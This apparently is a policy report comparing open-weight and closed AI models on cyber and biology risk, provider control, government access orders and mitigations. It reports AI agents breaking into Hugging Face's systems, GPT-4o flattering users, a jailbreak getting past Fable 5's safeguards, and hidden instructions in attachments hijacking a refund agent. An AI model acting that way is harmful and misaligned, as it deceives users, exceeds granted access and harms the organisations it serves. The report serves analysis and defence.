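Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the model and the ability measured. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, implying a lag of six months rather than four. In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability, while AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks.

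CAISI measured the closed models in the table without the system-level safeguards of the public versions. A criminal choosing between GLM-5.2 and the public GPT-5.5 may therefore find GLM-5.2 more useful, although it is the weaker model. A capability lag measured this way can understate the marginal risk.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

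Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest US models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The most serious result on that test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 on average.

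The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 24 per cent, while CAISI's assessment of 8 July gives 21.4 per cent. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference. Kimi K3's score of 32 per cent also comes from the joint assessment, so it is best compared with the 24 per cent.

An average result can understate a model's usefulness to an attacker, who may need only one success. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10 per cent, ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The best closed models completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts.

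The simulated network is also easier to attack than a well-run real one. No staff or software defends it, a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path that leads to the final goal. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Many small businesses have networks like that. But four closed models that were already public had completed the same simulated attack, so Kimi K3's release mainly gave this ability to people whom closed providers' safeguards would have stopped.

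### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, less than two months after GLM-5.2 came out. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.AI kept the same base model and trained it on longer and more varied tasks.

By Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above the 83.8 per cent Z.AI reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for Mythos 5. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six. Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, a larger gain from the extra time.

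Other evaluators confirmed this large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was around four months behind the leading US systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

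The gap was even smaller in Anthropic's tests, published on 29 September, where GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards "significantly increase" what malicious actors can do.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but other evidence supports Anthropic's finding about ability. Z.AI's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.AI and CAISI may have run the test differently. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, which is also consistent with a lag of four or five months.

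GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. Irregular, an AI security company, gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route through a simulated network and recover when an approach failed. The model completed three at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

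Irregular also found that code remembered from training may inflate bug-finding scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, remembered code had helped the model. A model that remembers the original program can notice what changed, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Closed models do this too, so the lag between open and closed models may not change much.

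Together, the tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at turning a single flaw into a working attack but well behind the newest closed models at carrying out a whole break-in. If so, its release helps skilled hackers, who can plan an operation themselves and want exploits faster, more than it helps beginners, who need the model to do everything.

### What Z.AI's two-week delay could achieve

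On 14 August, Z.AI began a two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights, during which selected security partners had access to the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

Z.AI's safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. The company also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Of these protections, only the trained refusals are included when someone downloads the model. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. Z.AI then published the weights under the MIT licence, which places very few restrictions on users.

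*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

A delay gives defenders a head start, but two weeks is short. In the hypothetical example, defenders who fix 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month would fix only about 5 per cent in two weeks, compared with about a third in four months. The head start also depends on who gets early access. People who maintain a vulnerable program but aren't among the partners benefit only if a partner finds the flaw and tells them.

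SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.AI used the model to find 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines. But someone still has to write a fix for each flaw and users have to install it, and two weeks is rarely enough time for both.

A delay before publication also gives the developer a last chance to cancel the release. If tests during the delay show that the model is too dangerous, the developer can keep it behind an API or train it further. A delay is therefore useful even if defenders fix nothing, as long as the developer is willing to change its plans.

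### Distillation and the limits of closed access

Keeping weights private stops outsiders from copying a model, but they can still train their own models on its answers. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned about this practice in a joint advisory. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

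The companies allegedly sent their requests to versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok through the developers' own APIs, through cloud companies and through resellers that hide their customers' identities. Spreading requests this way made it hard for any one provider to notice the pattern. The agencies advised American developers to improve detection, alter the answers they give to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another.

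If the accusations are right, closed access slows the spread of an ability but does not prevent it, which affects the baseline for marginal risk. Even if Z.AI had never published GLM-5.3, it would still have had a model with strong hacking skills, and Chinese state hackers might have been able to use it. Publishing the model mattered mainly because it gave everyone else access.

It is unclear how much distillation shortens the lag. The number of tokens extracted doesn't measure how much of a model's ability came from them, and Z.AI attributes GLM-5.3's hacking skills to its own additional training. A developer that trained on American models' answers would still need the computing power and staff to build a model. Better detection of distillation might lengthen the lag, but the advisory alone isn't enough to estimate by how many months.

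### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, a hacker or group broke into several South Korean financial institutions. The breaches affected at least seven institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of these people, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026), in *[EXPLAINER] How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. The stolen records included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

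Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese tool that uses AI to scan for weaknesses and plan an attack. Companies use such tools to test their own defences. The House committees' November report presents the breaches as an "early warning" about Chinese open-weight models. Citing public reports, it describes the tool as powered by a DeepSeek model.

*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found the attacker had used ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6, and had worked partly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, but The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike had not identified the person.

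The breaches are good evidence that criminals now use open-weight models in real attacks, but much weaker evidence that these models add to what attackers could already do with closed ones. That depends partly on whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's weights privately or used DeepSeek's own API, which the company could have monitored, and on whether closed models refused any of the work. If Grok 4.6 would have done everything that DeepSeek's model did, the published weights may have done little more than save the attacker some money.

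South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said after the breaches that AI had let people hack easily without specialised skills. Tools such as ARTEX probably lower the skill required, but nobody yet knows how skilled this attacker was.

It is also unclear whether an earlier attack on Taiwan's government used an open model. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that the attack used open-source AI agents, but open-source agent software can also run on closed models.

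### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearest example of an open-weight model helping defenders began in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI, a closed provider, broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI controlled the models and could monitor them, but this did not prevent the break-in.

Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 to investigate because, according to Axios, the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. Axios was summarising Hugging Face's own account and doesn't describe the requests, so it is hard to judge how often safeguards block this kind of work. They may do so because an investigator has to ask what a piece of malicious code does and how an intruder got in, and a filter may not be able to tell these questions from an attacker's.

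Self-hosting also keeps the logs in-house, which is especially useful after a break-in because the logs may contain passwords and customers' data. If the intruder was a provider's own model, as it was here, the victim has another reason not to depend on that provider.

Closed providers could solve part of this problem by giving trusted investigators versions with fewer restrictions. Anthropic already does something similar through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Defenders can therefore benefit from a powerful model without anyone publishing its weights.

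The drawback is that the provider decides who qualifies. Z.AI argues that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software should have the same tools as large companies. It has started a programme, Open Source Shield, to check selected projects for flaws and give their maintainers access to its models. Price also matters to these groups. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* (2026) describes a test on real flaws in open-source code in which GLM-5.3 did about as well as Opus 4.8 for much less money.

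An attacker can use a newly found flaw the same day, while a defender has to fix it and wait for users to install the update. Releasing a model therefore probably helps attackers more in the first weeks and defenders more later, once they have used the model to find and fix old flaws. Organisations that rarely update their software may never get the later benefit.

A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should concentrate on better cybersecurity because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle". That may be true over several years, but slowing the spread of a dangerous ability can still help, because defenders can use even a few months to fix flaws.

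### Biology

Marginal risk is harder to estimate for biological weapons. CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions. The model answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but it answered many more than the American models in the comparison and gave more detail than they did. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weaker, but not that the model makes anyone more dangerous.

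A direct measure would compare people's success at a relevant laboratory task, or at a harmless substitute for one:

marginal uplift = success rate with the open-weight model − success rate with the best alternative

The best alternative to an open-weight model might be a closed model with its safeguards on, a search engine or a textbook. If 12 per cent of test participants succeeded with the open-weight model and 10 per cent with the alternative, the release would add two percentage points to the success rate, even if the model's answers looked alarming. That difference would be an incomplete measure of the added risk, because a real attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

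OpenAI's reassuring biology tests of gpt-oss are too old to settle the question for current models. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, but it tested only cyber abilities and warns against applying its results to other fields.

A lag would also help less in biology. Software companies can fix a flaw and distribute the fix within days, but vaccines, treatments and better disease surveillance usually take much longer than a few months to develop and deploy. Researchers also cannot wait for incidents to reveal the added risk. If a release hypothetically doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, decades could pass without an attack, and nobody could tell that the risk had changed.

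## How closed providers can steer, monitor and cut off their users

The controls that let a closed provider stop a hacker also give it power over its ordinary customers. The table lists five of these powers, what customers can see of each, and whether self-hosting removes it.

| Power | What a customer can observe | Does self-hosting remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the system prompt | The published prompt, if there is one, and changes in the answers | Yes |
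| Replacing or retraining the model | The version name, and changes in the answers | Yes |
| Sending requests to another model | A notice or log entry, if the provider supplies one | Yes |
| Logging requests and answers | The provider's stated policy, but not who reads the logs | Yes on the user's own computers, less completely on rented ones |
| Refusing requests or ending service | The refusal or closure, and sometimes a reason | Nobody can end the service, but trained refusals stay in the weights until someone removes them |

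A provider can misuse these powers by mistake, through an employee who breaks its rules, or as company policy. Customers may see the same bad answer in all three cases, but better testing can catch a mistake, internal checks can stop an employee, and a policy will probably change only if customers or governments object.

### Changing the system prompt

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation to make the bot give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. It did not name the person responsible, and outsiders cannot check its explanation.

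xAI also started publishing Grok's system prompts. In early July, readers could see a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI removed the line, but it later blamed a software update that had brought back other, outdated instructions for about 16 hours. Some of these told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it answered extremists in their own style.

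xAI said that an employee caused the May incident without authorisation and that the July incident was an error. But xAI had set out to make Grok less politically correct, and the error took that policy further than the company intended. The July incident also shows the limits of publishing a prompt, because customers cannot tell whether the published text includes every instruction the model receives.

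Other providers also publish their system prompts, including Anthropic for Claude. Anthropic does not treat tricks that make the model reveal its prompt as a security risk. Companies that use an API usually write their own system prompt, but the provider can add text that those companies never see.

### Replacing or retraining the model

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version.

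OpenAI traced the fault to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened another reward that had kept the flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because its other tests and user trials looked good.

This was an error, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to correct it. But a provider could use the same process to shift a model's political answers, adding to any slant the model already has. ChatGPT users could not decline the update. API customers can often choose a dated version of a model, which protects them from such changes until the provider retires that version.

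Customers can look for unannounced changes by asking the same questions regularly, but they need many answers. If the share of slanted answers rises from 10 to 15 per cent, a customer who collects 100 answers before the change and 100 after it could easily miss the rise, because the expected difference is about the same size as the standard error. With 1,000 answers each time, the expected difference is more than three times the standard error.

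### Sending requests to a weaker model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic tells users when this happens, and reported at launch that it affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

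What customers see depends on how they use the model. According to the model's system card, a safety document, Anthropic's apps name the model that answered. The API blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the customer has chosen to let another model answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the coding tool Claude Code put the notice in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

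Some users are also affected far more than the average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8 per cent of Artificial Analysis's tasks, and that the evaluators behind a test of long computer tasks saw refusals on about 35 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18 per cent accuracy when Opus 4.8 could answer the blocked questions and 55.56 per cent when every refusal counted as a failure. A biologist could therefore pay for Fable 5 but rarely be able to use it for work.

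Anthropic had set the classifiers to be cautious and expected to relax them. In August it cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that it adjusted its safeguards again in September with Fable 5.1.

Anthropic treated requests for help with developing advanced language models differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would secretly make the answers less useful. The system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), lists three possible methods: altering the prompt, adding a pattern to the model's internal activity that pushes its answers in a chosen direction, or using a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about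 0.03 per cent of traffic.

Anthropic's stated reason for the covert limits on Claude Fable 5 was that recent models could speed up their own development, and it did not want to help the developers most willing to break its terms. Critics replied that the company was keeping its best model for its own research while sabotaging everyone else's. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, arguing that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but not to remove them.

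This was company policy, and customers would have found it very hard to discover themselves. If 0.03 per cent of requests get a weakened answer, a random sample of 1,000 requests has only a 26 per cent chance of including at least one. The customer would then have to recognise that the answer was deliberately weakened, even though models also give poor answers for ordinary reasons. The public learned of the policy because Anthropic disclosed it on one page of a 319-page document.

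### Keeping and reading requests

Anthropic keeps all requests to Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. This includes requests that business customers send through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic uses the records to find attacks that are spread across many requests and to reduce false alarms. It has promised not to train models on them, to log every time an employee looks at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

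Customers largely have to trust these promises. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the test's secret questions. A law firm or hospital might have stronger reasons to refuse. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers avoids this problem but has to protect its own logs.

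A provider can also expose users' data or be forced to keep it longer than it promised. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations. That May, a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order exempted some business customers and remained in force until late September.

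### What governments can demand

American and Chinese providers must both sometimes give their governments data. The main difference is how hard it is for each government to get it.

US investigators generally need a warrant from a judge to obtain the content of stored messages, and a provider can challenge the demand in court. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data it controls even if the data is stored abroad. This applies, for example, to a German company's data held in an American provider's data centre in Frankfurt.

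Foreigners outside the United States have less protection from US intelligence agencies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a temporary power that Congress has repeatedly renewed, has let the agencies collect these foreigners' communications through American companies. A special court approves the general rules each year but doesn't approve each target. The law covers a broad range of companies, probably including those that host AI models.

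China's 2021 Data Security Law adds to the National Intelligence Law by requiring organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data. The agencies need official approval, but no independent court can be relied on to block a demand. DeepSeek's privacy policy states that it stores users' data in China. A foreign customer would be unlikely to learn that an agency had asked for their data.

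The American system therefore offers most users better protection, but a European company negotiating with the US government, for example, may worry more about American access to its requests than Chinese access. If an organisation hosts the model itself, its requests don't go to an AI provider in either country, so a government that wants them has to approach the organisation or any cloud company it uses.

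### The June 2026 access order

The US government has also used a provider to decide who may use a model. Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary.

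Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for all customers, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to vetted partners |
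| 12 June | Offline for all customers | Offline for all customers |
| 26 June | Still offline | Government allows access for listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Back online worldwide | Available to approved partners |

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) presents the finding as minor. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If that is right, the technique gave attackers almost no new capability.

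Government officials, however, thought Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders have mostly Anthropic's version of the technical facts.

In his second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

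To get the remaining controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The government can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

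### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines in detail. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it inform a company that an export needs a licence because military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia might obtain the item.

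The department had often sent semiconductor companies such private letters about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

Treating the use of a model through an API as an export was also new. Customers who send a question to Fable 5 receive an answer but not the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department did not yet have that power.

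Mayer Brown's lawyers find some factual support for the order, since the models' reported hacking abilities would plausibly interest foreign military intelligence. That concern supports restricting users in China and Russia more strongly than it supports barring a Canadian.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's lawyers, confirms that the suit ended after access returned. The case produced no ruling on whether the government has the power to issue such an order, so companies have to plan as though it might issue another.

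### State influence through a closed provider

The June order affected Fable 5's content indirectly. As a result of negotiations between one company and one government, customers around the world got a model that refused more coding requests than the one that had gone offline. Unlike China's content rules, the order did not dictate what the model said about any political subject.

The government can also influence providers without a formal order. On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Anthropic has since promised to give officials earlier access to some models and advance copies of its reports on misuse. These arrangements may help stop attacks, but they also let some information about users' activity reach the government without a court order.

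Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch". In *Dependence Day?*, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, urged European countries and companies to prioritize reducing this dependence.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, one day after the order. It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's general index, below Claude Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55), which both remained available. A customer who had lost access to Fable 5 could therefore get better performance from another closed model than from GLM-5.2. The advantage of GLM-5.2 was that neither Z.AI nor a government could switch off a downloaded copy.

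That protection does not extend to future models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites reports that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI, including open weights. If Beijing adopted these controls, users could keep the models they had downloaded, but those models would gradually become outdated. Users would depend on a foreign state for new versions, much as Fable 5's customers depended on one for access.

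### What closed control protects

The same control lets a provider correct faults quickly. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o from hundreds of millions of users within days. Anthropic's new classifier applied to every Fable 5 user at once.

Logs let a provider see patterns that a single conversation does not reveal. An attacker might split a request for help with a break-in into dozens of harmless-looking questions, or spread them across several accounts. The provider can use its logs to connect the questions and ban the accounts, as OpenAI did with state-linked hackers using its models. Banned users can try to return, but they have to create new accounts and risk detection again.

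Outside tests suggest that a provider's safeguards can be considerably stronger than the trained refusals in an open-weight model. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in Anthropic's bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) for Fable 5. But the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

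Strong safeguards also have costs for legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when closed models' filters hampered the investigation of its break-in.

Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale for deciding how urgently a provider should respond to a jailbreak. It scores how much a technique adds to the tools an attacker already has, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. If the technique adds nothing, the scoring stops there. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, Amazon's discovery would probably have received the lowest rating.

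This is marginal risk applied to a jailbreak, with the same shifting baseline. As downloadable models improve, a jailbreak that gives access to the same ability gets a lower score. A government worried about the ability itself might not accept that as a reason to worry less.

Reputation and contracts can also restrain providers. Anthropic reversed its hidden limits after about a day of criticism, and OpenAI published a detailed explanation of its mistake with GPT-4o. But reputation only restrains conduct that people know about, so a provider may never face complaints about a limit it keeps secret. A business contract can restrict how a provider uses data or require notice before it retires a model, but it cannot oblige the provider to disobey a government order.

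### Theft of closed weights

All these protections depend on the provider keeping control of the weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without filters, logs or account checks, and could remove its refusals with the methods that work on open-weight models.

Anthropic wrote in the June 2026 system card that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority, or that the risk was higher than for other generally available models. The security standard it applied, ASL-3, is aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers.

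Anthropic's admission is its own judgement of its defences, and outsiders cannot inspect them closely enough to confirm it. But the admission is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest in appearing secure. Other closed providers may be better or worse protected.

One defence against theft of a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, which would fill about 753 gigabytes at one byte each. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy them in under two hours. At one megabit per second, copying would take about ten weeks, giving security staff far more time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee with permission to move the files, or someone who removed a storage device.

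A trusted customer can also leak a model. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Letting customers run closed weights on their own computers increases this risk, but some customers want to do so for privacy.

Stealing a model's weights does not necessarily have the same effect as publishing them. A state that stole Mythos 5 might keep it secret to preserve its advantage, so ordinary criminals would gain nothing. But defenders could not examine the stolen copy or use it to find flaws, and they might not know that an adversary had it.

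## What users and governments can do about each kind of risk

An organisation that adopts a model can limit both the developer's influence on its product and the damage from attacks. It can do almost nothing about misuse by strangers, who can download the same weights. Governments can act on all three risks, but once a model is public they can only regulate the people who host, buy, run or sell it.

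### Measures for an organisation choosing a model

Suppose a European travel company fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models as a customer-service agent. The agent reads messages and attachments, looks up bookings, answers questions about destinations and issues refunds. The table shows how six measures would help.

| Measure | Risk it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting | Alibaba reading requests, changing the model or cutting off access | Any slant or flaw in the weights; the company must supply its own filters and protect its own logs |
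| Tests on the company's own task | Slanted or wrong answers to the kinds of question tested | Rare triggers, and subjects nobody thought to test |
| Comparison with an unrelated model | Blaming Qwen for a fault common to most models, or missing one that is peculiar to Qwen | Slants that both models share |
| Records of the model's origin | Inheriting a known fault without realising it | Faults that nobody has discovered |
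| Limits on the agent's permissions | Damage from hijacking or a backdoor | Harm the agent can do within the limits |
| Ability to switch supplier | Dependence on one developer | Faults in the replacement |

Even the House committees, which are critical of Chinese models, accept that self-hosting them on American servers, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS.

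For its tests, the company should use the exact copy it will deploy, with its own system prompt, in every language its customers speak. It might collect 300 realistic questions about travel to China, Taiwan and Tibet. If none of the answers is slanted, the highest slant rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, comes from:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a p of about 1 per cent. If customers ask 500 such questions a day, the agent could still give five slanted answers a day.

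The company should also ask an unrelated model, such as one from Mistral, the same questions. If graders mark 12 of the agent's 300 answers and 9 of Mistral's as slanted, the difference is one percentage point. That is less than its standard error of about 1.5 points, so the test provides no good evidence of a slant specific to Qwen. If they mark 45 of the agent's answers and 9 of Mistral's, the difference is 12 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company could then retrain the model or have the agent reply to these questions with text written by staff.

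Limiting the agent's permissions matters most for security, because it works whatever makes the agent misbehave. A customer might attach a document with hidden instructions to refund a trip they have already taken. If attackers send 1,000 such documents and 2 per cent of them work, a company whose agent can refund whole bookings averaging €3,000 loses €60,000. If staff must approve any refund above €100, it loses at most €2,000. The limit has to be in ordinary software outside the model, since a hijacked agent can ignore a limit in its prompt. The same software should let the agent see only the bookings of the customer it is serving.

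A record of the model's origin would include the base model's name and version, the file's hash, and a list of everyone who has fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model. When researchers report a fault in a Qwen model, a company that keeps this record can check the same day whether it is affected. A company that buys a finished agent should ask the seller for the record, because the seller may not volunteer it, as Cursor's users found with Composer 2.

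The company should keep its test questions and fine-tuning data separate from the model so that it can reuse them if it switches to another. The Mistral model from the comparison could serve as the backup. The company will eventually want a newer version of its current model, and the licence for that version may have terms it can't accept. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

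If the company chose a closed model instead, it could still test the agent, compare it with another, limit its permissions and prepare to switch. The provider would receive the company's requests and could change the model, so the company would need a contract covering data use and notice of changes. Preparing to switch would be more urgent, because a closed model can become unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did in June 2026.

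### What governments can control after a release

After a release, a government can still regulate hosting, large-scale computing, its own purchases and commercial use.

Rules for hosts would affect the many users who do not run models themselves. A government could require cloud companies to add filters to the open-weight models they serve, or tell model-sharing sites to remove versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. People who already have a copy could ignore these rules, as could sites in other countries.

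Large-scale computing is harder to hide than computing on a laptop. The most capable open-weight models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Many criminal groups would have to rent that hardware, and a government could require cloud companies to check who their customers are. Those checks wouldn't cover people running small models, which work on a good laptop and keep improving. Monitoring rented computers would also give cloud companies some of the power over customers that closed providers have now.

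Rules on procurement and commercial use affect only organisations that obey the law. They can protect government agencies and consumers from slanted answers or insecure agents, but they do little about misuse, because malicious users such as hackers can ignore them.

| Measure | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General US ban on Chinese open-weight models | None |
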